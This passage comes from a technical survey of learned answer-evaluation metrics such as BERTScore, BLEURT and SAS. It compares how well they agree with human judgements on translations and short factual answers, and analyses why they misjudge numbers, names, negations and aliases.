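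The third stage is fine-tuning on human ratings of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also runs competitions for translation systems and metrics. Sellam and colleagues trained on ratings from earlier years and tested on the following year's. The training set had 5,360 rated sentences for the 2017 test and 147,691 for the 2019 test.

The Wikipedia stage matters most when the texts to be scored differ from the rated ones used in training. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training BLEURT mostly on poor translations and testing it mostly on good ones. Without the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT agreed with human ratings less than BLEU did once the mismatch became large. With it, BLEURT did worse than the older metrics only in the most extreme case, where 11.9% of the training ratings remained. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who applies BLEURT to answers from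 newer models, though the experiment used only translations.

### BLEURT-20

Since October 2021, Google Research has recommended a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network) called BLEURT-20 in its documentation for the BLEURT software. BLEURT-20 developed from work by Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*.

BLEURT-20 differs from the original BLEURT mainly in using a larger, multilingual network. The original was for English and used BERT models with 12 or 24 layers. BLEURT-20 uses RemBERT, which has 32 layers and 579 million parameters and was pretrained on text in 104 languages. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned RemBERT on 479,000 rated translations into 12 languages. The fine-tuned model also worked on languages for which it had no ratings, such as Polish and Japanese, and it did better on these as more languages were included in fine-tuning.

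A network of this size is slow, so researchers trained smaller ones to reproduce its scores, using 80 million automatically altered sentence pairs from Wikipedia. A 12-layer network with less than a third of the parameters kept 92.6% of the large network's agreement with human ratings on translations out of English. Google Research also offers such smaller checkpoints, but warns against comparing their scores directly with those of the full model.

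Long texts can also be a problem, because the large RemBERT in these experiments accepted 128 tokens at a time, shared between the reference and the candidate. Before scoring answers of a paragraph or more, a researcher should check the checkpoint's token limit and how the software handles text that exceeds it.

#### Why a BLEURT score is not a probability

BLEURT-20's scores run roughly from 0, for a random output, to 1, for a perfect one. The formula does not confine scores to that range, and Google Research notes that some fall below 0 or above 1, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the answer is right.

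BLEURT learned from WMT ratings of how far raters agreed that a translation adequately expressed the meaning of the reference, rather than from labels of right and wrong. A rater could reasonably give a high rating to a long sentence with one wrong date, although a question might ask only for that date. Google Research adds that these ratings tend to correlate with fluency, and that the artificially damaged training sentences make the two harder to separate.

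A score of 0.8 is therefore an estimate of a translation rating. To find out how often answers with that score are correct, a researcher needs answers that people have labelled right or wrong. According to the documentation, individual scores are noisy and should be averaged over a whole test.

### What the two metrics share and where they differ

Neither metric takes the question as input, so neither score can account for the fact that "teachers" is unnecessary in the earlier pair "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". Researchers can add the question to both texts before computing BERTScore, but this is not part of the standard procedure.

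A BERTScore is easier to inspect than a BLEURT score because its table of similarities shows which tokens matched and which lowered the score, as in the "tip A" example. BLEURT gives no such breakdown, but users can fine-tune it on their own ratings, which could train it to penalize a wrong name more than a missing article. BERTScore has only a few settings to adjust.

Swapping the reference and the candidate exchanges BERTScore's precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. The swap can change BLEURT's score, because BLEURT was trained on pairs in a fixed order, so users need to pass the two texts in that order.

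Both metrics take more computation than counting words, but BERTScore is still quick. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translations with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for sacreBLEU. The 12-layer version of RemBERT processed 86 pairs per second with a graphics card and 4.8 without one.

### Original results on translation

When introduced, both metrics correlated with human ratings much better than BLEU did. Sellam and colleagues compared all three on individual sentences machine-translated into English. The table gives each metric's Kendall's τ with human ratings for each year's test, averaged over seven source languages.

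| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, computed per sentence | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the Wikipedia stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

Most of the improvement in correlation with human ratings came from replacing BLEU with BERTScore. BLEURT added another 0.045 in 2017 and less than 0.03 in 2018 and 2019, and it tied with BERTScore on WMT's official measure for 2019. The coefficients are lower in 2018 and 2019 partly because the human ratings for those years were noisier.

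BERTScore's advantage over BLEU was much smaller when Zhang and colleagues compared whole translation systems. In the 2018 test, BLEU's average scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.97 with human judgement for six of the seven languages translated into English, and BERTScore reached at least 0.99 for the same six. For Turkish, which had only five systems to compare, BERTScore's correlation was 0.50, lower than BLEU's 0.66.

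Zhang and colleagues also looked for sentences where BERTScore's ranking differed from the human ranking. They ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to the reference, with 1 as the most similar. One reference mentioned a "lack of knowledge of the German language", and the translation changed the language to English. This translation was 558th in the human ranking, 313th in BLEU's and 131st in BERTScore's. Another reference gave a man's height as about "5ft 11in", and the translation had "1,80 metres", which is nearly the same. That translation was 124th in the human ranking and 551st in BERTScore's.

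The researchers picked these cases because the rankings differed so much, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. But these errors matter in question answering, where the language or the height may be the whole answer. In the first case, BERTScore was also further from the human ranking than BLEU was.

BERTScore did better than BLEU with changes of word order. Zhang and colleagues tested both metrics on pairs of questions that share nearly all their words. Some pairs have the same meaning, and others have different meanings, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a pair with the same meaning scored above a pair with different meanings. This happened 69% of the time with BERTScore and 53% with BLEU, where guessing would give 50%.

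### Standing in translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many of the metrics entered in WMT's competition used large language models. Google's entry, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The organisers included nine older metrics for comparison, including BERTScore but not BLEURT.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that metrics using strong language models were the best at ranking whole translation systems. On individual passages, however, BERTScore ranked highest along with two other older metrics: YiSi-1, which also compares embeddings, and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. All three ranked above trained metrics that had done well in recent years.

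The organisers called this result surprising and said it needed more analysis. They had deliberately chosen difficult and longer texts that year and added languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. It is too early to conclude that BERTScore is generally better than its successors, but newer metrics have not made it obsolete.

WMT does not let any metric decide its main competition. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the translation systems automatically only until human ratings were ready. They warned that automatic rankings may favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar metric to choose among them. WMT (2026) continued the competition for metrics, including automated evaluation among the tasks for its October conference in Budapest.

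### Evidence from other tasks

BERTScore's success on translation does not automatically carry over to other tasks. Scialom and Hill (2021), in *BEAMetrics*, note that researchers began using it for summaries because it had done so well on translations, although it performs weakly on summaries. According to Oliva and colleagues, its developers first tested it on translation, image captions and paraphrases, none of which is question answering.

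The best settings for BERTScore can vary greatly between tasks, as the captioning results show. Zhang and colleagues compared twelve captioning systems by the share of their captions that people found at least as good as human ones. BERTScore's F1, which they recommend for translation, had a correlation of only 0.32 with this measure. Recall alone had a correlation of 0.89, or 0.92 with rarity weights, while precision had a correlation of −0.11. They suggest that people cared mainly about whether a caption mentioned the important objects.

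BLEURT was tested on short descriptions that programs generated from database facts about things such as buildings and cities. Without training on any ratings of these descriptions, it agreed with human raters about as well as BERTScore did. A version that had not been trained on translation ratings became competitive with older metrics after fine-tuning on 836 rated descriptions.

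## Agreement with human judgement on short answers

On translations, BERTScore and BLEURT match human ratings more closely than BLEU does. On short answers to questions, a simple count of shared words often matches human ratings more closely than they do. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between 2019 and 2022. The models that wrote the answers in those studies are long out of date, but the comparison of metrics is still informative because a metric gives the same answer the same score whichever model wrote it.

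### Ratings from 1 to 5 on three reading tests

Chen and colleagues rated 1,300 answers that did not exactly match a reference. Of these, 500 came from NarrativeQA, whose questions are about plot summaries of books and films and have two reference answers each. Another 300 came from SemEval-2018 Task 11, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, which the researchers made free-form by using the correct option as the reference answer. One of its questions is why some people threw away their old batteries, and the reference is "They were no longer useful". The last 500 came from ROPES, whose questions have two options.

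A generative model wrote the answers for NarrativeQA and SemEval, while those for ROPES came from a version of BERT that copies a phrase from the passage. Two of the researchers rated all the answers, and their ratings had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 on each dataset. Disagreement between raters therefore explains little of the gap between the metrics' scores and the human ratings.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the averaged ratings. METEOR is an overlap metric from machine translation that also matches synonyms and words with the same stem. It gives recall more weight than precision.

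| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.752 | 0.642 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.570 | – |
| BLEU-1 | 0.617 | 0.443 | – |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.591 |
| BERTScore | 0.733 | 0.406 | 0.448 |
| BERTScore with passage and question | 0.741 | 0.415 | 0.434 |

On NarrativeQA, the top three metrics are too close to separate with confidence. With 500 answers, a correlation of 0.733 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.77, which includes the correlations for both ROUGE-L and METEOR. The order of BERTScore and ROUGE-L also depends on the choice of coefficient, with ROUGE-L slightly ahead on Kendall's τ (0.577 versus 0.573).

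The result is clearer on SemEval, where every metric in the table did worse than on NarrativeQA and BERTScore fell the furthest. BERTScore's margin is roughly 0.30 to 0.50, well below ROUGE-L's 0.570. This is also more surprising, because SemEval's reference answers are worded more freely than NarrativeQA's and often share no words with the passage or question, so a metric based on meaning should be most useful there. On ROPES, BERTScore also trailed token F1 by 0.14, even though token F1 gives the wrong answer "tip A" two thirds of the credit.

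Chen and colleagues tried to improve BERTScore by giving BERT the passage, question and answer together, but comparing only the embeddings of the answer's words. In principle, this lets the embedding of "two men" reflect a passage in which the two men are drug dealers. The correlation with human judgement rose by less than 0.01 on NarrativeQA and SemEval, which was not statistically significant, and fell slightly on ROPES. BERT's training had not included passages, questions and answers joined in this way, and the researchers thought that fine-tuning it on question answering might work better.

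Sentence Mover's Similarity, which compares averaged embeddings of whole sentences, had done well on summaries and student essays. Here it reached 0.474 on NarrativeQA, 0.488 on SemEval and 0.376 on ROPES, also below the best overlap metric on every test.

### Pairs that share a word and pairs that don't

A single correlation for a whole test can hide the cases where a learned metric is most useful. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* therefore reports separate results for pairs of answers that share no words (token F1 of zero) and pairs that share at least one.

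The study covers three datasets. For SQuAD and its German counterpart GermanQuAD, the researchers paired different people's reference answers to the same question. Two of them labelled each pair as dissimilar ("power steering" and "air conditioning"), approximately similar ("Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley", where one is less detailed) or equivalent ("UV" and "ultraviolet"). A third broke ties. The third dataset, NQ-open, consists of questions to be answered without a given passage. Its pairs, unlike those from the other two datasets, contain model answers, which people had already labelled definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect.

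The table gives Pearson correlations with these labels. "None" and "some" refer to shared words.

| | SQuAD, none | SQuAD, some | German, none | German, some | NQ-open, none | NQ-open, some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 566 | 376 | 137 | 288 | 3,118 | 540 |
| Token F1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.21 | 0.30 |
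| Plain BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, network trained on sentence similarity | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

When two answers share no words, token F1 is always 0 and therefore uninformative. On such pairs from SQuAD, plain BERTScore had a correlation of 0.27 with human judgement, while METEOR reached 0.38 with the help of WordNet, a hand-built database of synonyms and other word relations. METEOR also did better than BERTScore on the NQ-open pairs without shared words, where BERTScore only matched ROUGE-L.

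The advantage over token F1 disappears once the answers share a word. The two metrics tie on SQuAD, and token F1 is slightly ahead in German. On NQ-open, token F1 leads 0.37 to 0.16, a gap too large to attribute to chance with 540 pairs. The NQ-open figures deserve the most weight for judging models, because the other two datasets compare answers from two people, which can differ in meaning and still both be acceptable.

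#### The cross-encoder

The study introduced a metric called SAS, a cross-encoder in which one network reads both answers together, as in BLEURT. SAS uses a version of RoBERTa-large trained on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs rated for similarity of meaning, rather than on answers to questions. One of the study's examples asks how many plant species there are in the Amazon region. The reference is "40,000" and the prediction is "tens of thousands". The pair's score was 0.50 from human raters, 0.55 from SAS and 0 from token F1.

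The cross-encoder has the highest Pearson's r with human judgement in all six columns. By Kendall's τ, it falls slightly behind the trained BERTScore on English pairs with no shared words, with 0.29 against 0.32 on SQuAD and 0.13 against 0.16 on NQ-open. Plain BERTScore matches the cross-encoder's 0.13 on those NQ-open pairs.

On SQuAD pairs with shared words, the cross-encoder's correlation with the majority human label was 0.75, higher than the 0.68 between the first two annotators. The majority label is less noisy than either annotator's own labels, so this result doesn't show that the cross-encoder judges similarity better than people do. On pairs with no shared words, the correlation between the annotators was only 0.61, so even people found these hard.

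Training on sentence similarity seems to matter more than the way the two answers are compared. The network from the trained BERTScore can also produce one embedding for each whole answer. Comparing these embeddings by cosine similarity gave nearly the same results as matching token by token, with 0.48 and 0.69 on SQuAD. Plain BERTScore uses a different network, so training may not explain all of the difference between it and the trained version.

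On SQuAD, plain BERTScore worked best with embeddings from the first two layers of BERT-base rather than the ninth, which is the layer recommended for translation, although the choice made little difference. With the network trained on sentence similarity, the last layer was far better than any other.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, trained similarity models on pairs of names for the same American public figures. They report higher correlations with human judgement on answers that share no words. Names are a natural target because short answers are often names and one person may have several.

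### Answer equivalence on SQuAD

Bulian and colleagues published the largest of the three collections, with 23,260 human ratings of 17,655 examples. They used 9,090 examples to train their metric, BEM, and split the rest into a development set of 2,734 and a test set of 5,831, with no passages in common.

The candidate answers for training came from five copies of ALBERT. Each copy answered the fifth of SQuAD's training questions that had been left out of its own training. The candidates for comparing metrics came from three other models, BiDAF, XLNet and Luke. Where an example had several ratings, the majority rating was used. The raters agreed unanimously on more than 88% of these examples.

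The table gives Spearman correlations with the yes-or-no judgement of equivalence.

| Metric | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.571 | 0.524 |
| BLEURT | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| LERC | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| Token F1 | 0.724 | 0.691 |
| BEM | 0.799 | 0.791 |

BLEURT did clearly better than BERTScore, but both did worse than token F1. LERC, a network trained on human ratings of answers to other reading questions, also did worse than token F1, but only by about 0.01. BEM, which did best, takes the question as input, unlike BERTScore, BLEURT and token F1. It was also the only metric trained on examples of the same rating task with the same kind of question. Its lead is therefore evidence that training on answer judgements helps, but much weaker evidence that learned metrics in general suit short answers.

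The general metrics rank in the same order by accuracy. When scores above 0.5 counted as "equivalent", token F1 matched human judgements on 76% of the test set, BLEURT on 73% and BERTScore on 70%, compared with 90% for BEM. Choosing the cut-off on the training data raised token F1's accuracy to 83%, but BERTScore's only to 71%.

Token F1 agrees with raters largely because it separates answers that share words with the reference from those that share none. The vast majority of the answers that raters called completely different had no word in common with the reference, so token F1 gave them 0. Among answers with a score above 0, the proportion judged equivalent was similar at high and low scores, so a score of 0.8 is not much better evidence of equivalence than one of 0.4. For example, "June" gets 0.67 against "every June", but raters did not accept it.

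This appears to conflict with the correlation of 0.60 that token F1 reached on SQuAD pairs with shared words. The results may differ because people were asked to make different judgements. The similarity labels have a middle class for answers that leave out a detail, such as "Priestley", and a missing word similarly lowers token F1. A yes-or-no judgement of equivalence has no middle class, so a partial token F1 score is less informative.

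The lead of token F1 over BERTScore also depended on which model wrote the answers:

| Answers from | Token F1 accuracy | BERTScore accuracy | Ratings of "equivalent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 79.3% | 69.1% | 38.8% |
| XLNet | 77.3% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Luke | 74.6% | 73.8% | 58.9% |

BiDAF was by far the weakest of the three models. It probably gave more answers unrelated to the reference, and counting shared words is enough to reject those. Token F1's lead was less than one point for Luke, the strongest model, and could be even smaller on answers from today's models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

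### When a general learned metric helps

Whether the candidate and the reference share any words explains much of these results. When they share none, token F1 is zero whether or not the answer is correct, so even a learned metric that has not been trained on answers can add information. When they do share words, counting them is usually as good as plain BERTScore and sometimes much better. Which metric agrees better with human judgement on a whole test therefore depends partly on how many correct answers share no words with the reference.

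The SemEval results do not fit this account well, because BERTScore had no advantage there even though the answers were freely worded. The results are not broken down by how many words each answer shares with the reference, so they don't show whether BERTScore failed on paraphrases or on wrong answers that resembled the reference.

Several features of the three studies favour word counting. In SQuAD and ROPES, the models copied their answers from a passage, and SQuAD's references are phrases from the same passage. A correct answer is then likely to repeat the reference's words. A model that answers from memory has no passage to copy from, so it may more often write a date in a different format from the reference or use a different name for a person.

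The studies did not use the strongest versions of the general learned metrics either. For English, all three ran plain BERTScore on BERT rather than RoBERTa-large, the network its developers recommend. Only Bulian and colleagues tested BLEURT. Results with networks trained on sentence similarity suggest that a stronger network might narrow the gap, but these studies don't show by how much.

They also cover only English and German. Both languages put spaces between most words, and their word endings change relatively little. In a language with many word endings, a correct answer can fail to match only because it is in a different grammatical case.

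### Measurements on newer models

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent equivalent, covers languages of this kind. Native speakers wrote its questions about facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known elsewhere. Most reference answers are short noun phrases. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, answered in the local language and in English when prompted for a short, correct answer. Two people judged each answer, which counted as correct only if both accepted it.

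The researchers measured agreement on individual answers with a point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson's r with one yes-or-no variable. Averaged over the six combinations of country and language, BLEURT scored 0.55 and ROUGE-L 0.48. Nearly all of that gap comes from the Ukrainian answers, where ROUGE-L scored only 0.15. One likely reason is that some ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters. Without the Ukrainian answers, BLEURT averages 0.55 and ROUGE-L 0.54.

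ChrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, beat both other metrics with 0.59. It gives partial credit when two forms of a name differ only in their endings, which may explain why its lead was largest in the local languages. On the English answers, all three metrics averaged between 0.49 and 0.53. On newer models and mostly short answers, then, BLEURT roughly matched word counting and fell slightly behind character counting. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a grader and shown the question, reached 0.79, though some of the answers it graded were its own.

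Libovický and colleagues give only system-level results for BERTScore. Its average Spearman correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ROUGE-L and 0.88 for BLEURT. On a second set of questions, about photographs, BERTScore's correlation was −0.27 and ROUGE-L's was 0.76. Each correlation is based on five models, so a single swap in the ranking can change it considerably, but the results give no reason to prefer BERTScore.

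A second study from 2025, *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng), looks more favourable to learned metrics. It collected 3,000 answers from five models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, to questions from five tests including SQuAD and TriviaQA. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers converted every metric's score to a yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5, then computed its Matthews correlation with the human judgements, which equals Pearson's r for two yes-or-no labels. The correlation was 0.07 for token F1, 0.06 for ROUGE-L, and 0.25 for both BERTScore and BLEURT.

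The main reason is that the references were short but the models often replied in full sentences, and the extra words pushed token F1 below the cut-off. Based on the published figures, token F1 accepted only about 40 of some 2,190 correct answers. BERTScore accepted about 720 of them, but also about 70 wrong answers. The comparison therefore shows more about how a fixed cut-off treats wordy answers than about how well the metrics rank short ones.

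BERTScore and BLEURT have almost identical results throughout, which Balamurali and Cheng attribute to converting the scores into yes-or-no labels. Two metrics that work so differently would rarely give the same labels to 3,000 answers, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them.

In *BALSAM* (2025), a test platform for Arabic language models, BERTScore did correlate better with human judgement than ROUGE and BLEU. Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so "book" and "the book" do not match as whole words. The correlations for all three metrics were low on average and varied widely between tasks. They generally improved when a language model extracted the answer from a longer reply before scoring. The platform also covers tasks such as creative writing, so its average is only indirect evidence about short answers.

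Some of the latest studies compare word-overlap metrics with a language-model grader. In *SeSE* (2025), two human assessors checked short answers to 500 questions. Token F1 agreed with them 62% of the time on average and GPT-5-mini agreed 94% of the time, while the assessors agreed with each other 95% of the time. *ListQA* (2026) covers newer models, with 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A language-model grader matched the human label on 92.8% of the items and agreed with people more often than a ROUGE cut-off did.

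*VākQA* (2026) tests a different kind of learned metric, BLASER-2.0, on short answers in Telugu, a language of southern India. BLASER-2.0 compares embeddings of whole sentences. Five native speakers rated 400 answers from Gemini and Gemma 3 models on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers use these ratings to check BLASER-2.0, exact match, token F1 and a language-model grader.

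## Why the metrics diverge on short factual answers

### A single word can be the whole answer

For the NQ-open question of who killed Natalie and Ann in *Sharp Objects*, the reference answer is "Amma", and a model answered "Luke". Token F1 returns 0 because the names don't match, while BERTScore returns their similarity, which need not be 0. Because each answer is a single name, neither metric has any other words to average over.

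Suppose that a wrong word has a similarity of 0.8 to the right one, a made-up figure, and that every other word in the answer matches perfectly. The two metrics then give these scores:

| Words in the answer | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The two metrics give similar scores for the 20-word answer but very different scores for the one-word answer. Which score is more accurate depends on the word. Zero is right for "Luke", but "Napoleon" also gets zero against "Napoleon's", where 0.8 would be better.

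BERTScore also has little context when an answer is one word, since no surrounding words indicate that "Amma" is a character in a story.

The similarity of two different names can be quite low. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report a plain BERTScore of 0.23 for "Amma" and "Luke". For a question about whether the NFL or the Premier League makes more money, the reference "National Football League" and the model's answer "the NFL" scored 0.43. Token F1 is 0 for both pairs, so only BERTScore ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. A cut-off of 0.5 would still reject both. These scores come from the second layer of BERT-base and are not on the same scale as those from RoBERTa-large.

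### Wrong numbers and wrong names

If the question is how much revenue grew and the reference is "2%", the answer "20%" gets a token F1 of 0. BERTScore gives it a higher score because numbers occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, one reporting a 2% increase in revenue and the other a 20% increase, which have a BERTScore of 0.97.

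Raw BERTScores are nearly always high, so a score of 0.97 means little without a comparison. The score can also depend more on how a number is written than on its size. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.976 against "Revenue increased by 40%", but only 0.964 against "Revenue increased by 3.56%". The tokeniser splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", and BERTScore has to match each piece to a token in the other sentence, whereas "4" and "40" are single tokens that match each other.

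Huang and colleagues tested how BERTScore responds to changed numbers, altering one number at a time in sentences from financial news, social media and company filings. When they altered numbers at random, BERTScore ranked the version with the closest number above the version of the same sentence with the most distant one 92% of the time. With more specific changes, such as an extra decimal place or a shifted date, the figure was 83%. They then compared altered pairs from two different sentences to see whether the pair with the smaller change scored higher. On the specific changes, it did so 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. FinBERT, a version of BERT with further training on financial documents, did no better.

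The last result probably makes BERTScore look worse than it is. Huang and colleagues measured change as an absolute difference, so moving from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a larger error than moving from 2 to 4, though few readers would agree. In question answering, a closer number is also not always a better answer, since 21% and 200% may be equally wrong if the answer is 20%.

When Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus removed the NQ-open pairs whose reference contained a number, plain BERTScore's Kendall's τ with human labels rose from 0.07 to 0.23 among pairs that shared a word. The correlation for the cross-encoder SAS fell from 0.41 to 0.35, so numbers are not equally hard for every learned metric. Overlap metrics can also misjudge dates that are only partly wrong. For example, "June 1965" gets a token F1 of 0.5 against "April 1965".

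#### Why two kinds of test disagree

Other controlled tests seem to show that learned metrics detect wrong names and numbers almost every time. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) put a single error into each of 1,000 English translations and tested whether metrics scored the damaged sentence below the original. In one sentence, the founding year of the Chinese consulate in Houston was changed from 1979 to 1997. For the most serious errors, which included wrong numbers, names and pronouns as well as negations and antonyms, BERTScore gave the damaged sentence a lower score 98.1% of the time and BLEURT-20 98.8%, compared with 80.3% for BLEU. An overlap metric gives both versions the same score if the altered word did not match the reference in the first place, and *DEMETR* counted ties as failures.

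The drop in score was often small, though. A wrong number lowered BERTScore by 4.4% as much as replacing the whole translation with a full stop. On the same scale, no learned metric in the study lost more than 7%. This is partly because all the reference sentences had 15 to 25 words, and one word in 20 is 5%. BERTScore's 33% drop when the sentence was merely put into lower case is harder to justify, even if that changes several words at once.

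*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested the metric on flawed machine translations from German, each paired with a human editor's correction and a separate human translation. With the separate translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the corrected version above the flawed one at least 97% of the time for every error type. In a second test, the corrected version was the reference, so BERTScore had to score the separate translation, which was correct but worded differently, above the flawed one, which used nearly the same words as the reference. Its accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for six of the seven error types, and to 73% for the seventh, untranslated words. BLEU's accuracy in the second test was under 13% for all seven.

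Grading answers is more like this harder test. Often one model gives the right answer in unexpected words, another gives a wrong answer that resembles the reference, and the grader has to judge both by the same standard. The grader rarely has to choose between an answer and a damaged copy of it.

The evidence is more limited for names than for numbers. In another of Hanna and Bojar's tests, BERTScore ranked correct translations above faulty ones in 86% of the cases where the two differed in names or technical terms, but the dataset was small. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) swapped names within news summaries, and BERTScore's average fell, as it should. They ran BLEURT only on translations, where they did not swap names.

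### Aliases, units and spelled-out numbers

Overlap metrics can give a correct answer a low score when its wording differs from the reference. One SQuAD question asks how much researchers now think sea levels will rise from 1990 to 2100. The reference is "50–140 cm" and the candidate is "0.5–1.4 m". Bulian and colleagues point out that token F1 is 0 even though the two ranges are the same.

An embedding does not convert centimetres to metres, so a learned metric can match a length written in both units only if training has taught it that the two strings go together. Results are uneven even for simple cases. According to Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, SAS gives "eleven" and "11" a score of 0.89 in one order and 0.09 in the other. They trained similarity models on pairs of digits and number words, with neighbouring numbers as examples of non-matches. The models improved little or not at all, and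 some got worse.

BERTScore can give a low score even to ordinary synonyms, which should suit it. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) gives an example about who arrived on the scene after a boy's parents had rescued him. The reference is "emergency responders" and the answer is "paramedics". Token F1 is 0, and BERTScore is 0.20 after rescaling to run from about the lowest to the highest score in the paper's data. LERC, which is trained on human ratings of answers, gives 0.62.

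That experiment used BERTScore with the recommended network, RoBERTa-large, and encoded each phrase in its original passage. BERTScore still did not beat token F1 on any of the three sets of 200 pairs. With the best threshold for each metric, token F1 was right 84%, 79.5% and 91% of the time, and BERTScore 81%, 79.5% and 82.5%. Deutsch and Roth note that when BERTScore or LERC improved on token F1, it was generally by recognising paraphrases that shared no words. Some of those paraphrases required world knowledge to recognise.

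#### Training on pairs of names

Matching names often requires such knowledge. Nothing in the strings "Randall Flagg" and "Walter Padick" indicates that they belong to the same character in *The Dark Tower*. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that names were the largest source of error among correct NQ-open answers that SAS had scored very low. Other cases included acronyms ("OWN" for "Oprah Winfrey Network"), medical terms ("scapula" for "shoulder blade") and descriptions ("the father of the radio" for Guglielmo Marconi).

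They therefore built a training set of 39,593 pairs of names from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. They included only Americans because most NQ-open questions are about the United States. About 14,100 pairs were two names for one person, such as an actor's legal name and stage name, and were labeled 1. The other 25,500 or so were random pairs, which the researchers labeled using SAS. They used the set to train a bi-encoder, a network that produces one embedding for each answer, and then used the same network for BERTScore.

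| Spearman correlation with human labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-open, no shared words: bi-encoder | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| NQ-open, no shared words: BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| NQ-open, some shared words: bi-encoder | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| NQ-open, some shared words: BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| SQuAD, no shared words: BERTScore | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SQuAD, some shared words: BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.70 |

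The improvement is small on NQ-open and negligible on SQuAD. Aliases usually share no words, yet the larger gains came on pairs that did share some. The network may have learned to separate different people more than to connect aliases. The researchers' example fits this explanation, since the BERTScore of "Amma" and "Luke" fell from 0.15 to 0.00. A set of American names also can't cover every alias, and the network may have learned some of SAS's mistakes from the labels.

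### Negation and swapped roles

A SQuAD question asks whether Tesla graduated from the university. The reference is "no", and the correct answer "He never graduated from the university" has a token F1 of 0 because they share no words. The wrong answer "yes" also gets 0. If the full sentence were the reference instead, the wrong answer "He graduated from the university" would score 0.89, since only "never" is missing. Overlap metrics can therefore score answers about the same fact too low or too high, depending on how the reference is worded.

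Learned metrics lower the score for a negation, but often not by much. Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, negated sentences from news articles with an automatic tool and compared them with the originals. BLEURT gave the negated texts an average of 0.77, slightly lower than BERTScore and BLEU, which both averaged between 0.81 and 0.86. All three metrics therefore scored a reversed statement as a fairly good match.

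This result is weaker because the tool was experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence, and because nobody asked people to rate the altered texts. The study also used an older, smaller BLEURT checkpoint than BLEURT-20. Still, the result agrees with other tests, including those of He and colleagues, in which BERTScore and BLEURT also fell as the number of negated sentences rose. That drop is enough to rank a text below its original, but it is little evidence of whether the score is low enough to mark the text wrong.

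Swapping two names can reverse an answer's meaning without changing which words it contains. Suppose the question is who beat whom in the 2023 Women's World Cup final, the reference is "Spain beat England", and the candidate is "England beat Spain". Token F1 and BLEU-1 are both 1, and ROUGE-L is 0.33. BERTScore falls somewhat because the context of each word changes, but every word still has an obvious match in the reference. When Koch and colleagues randomly shuffled whole texts, BLEU dropped almost to zero, while BERTScore stayed above 0.2 and BLEURT above 0.4.

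### The same two answers to a different question

Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question and its context. Bulian and colleagues give the question "When were the last Olympics?" with the answers "February 2022" and "4 months ago", which agree only if the question is asked in June 2022. In a SQuAD example about who Tesla thought would run the world of the future, the reference is "women" and the candidate is "Queen Bees". These are equivalent only because Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor for women, which a reader can learn only from the passage. Token F1 is 0, and there is no good reason to expect a high score from a general learned metric either.

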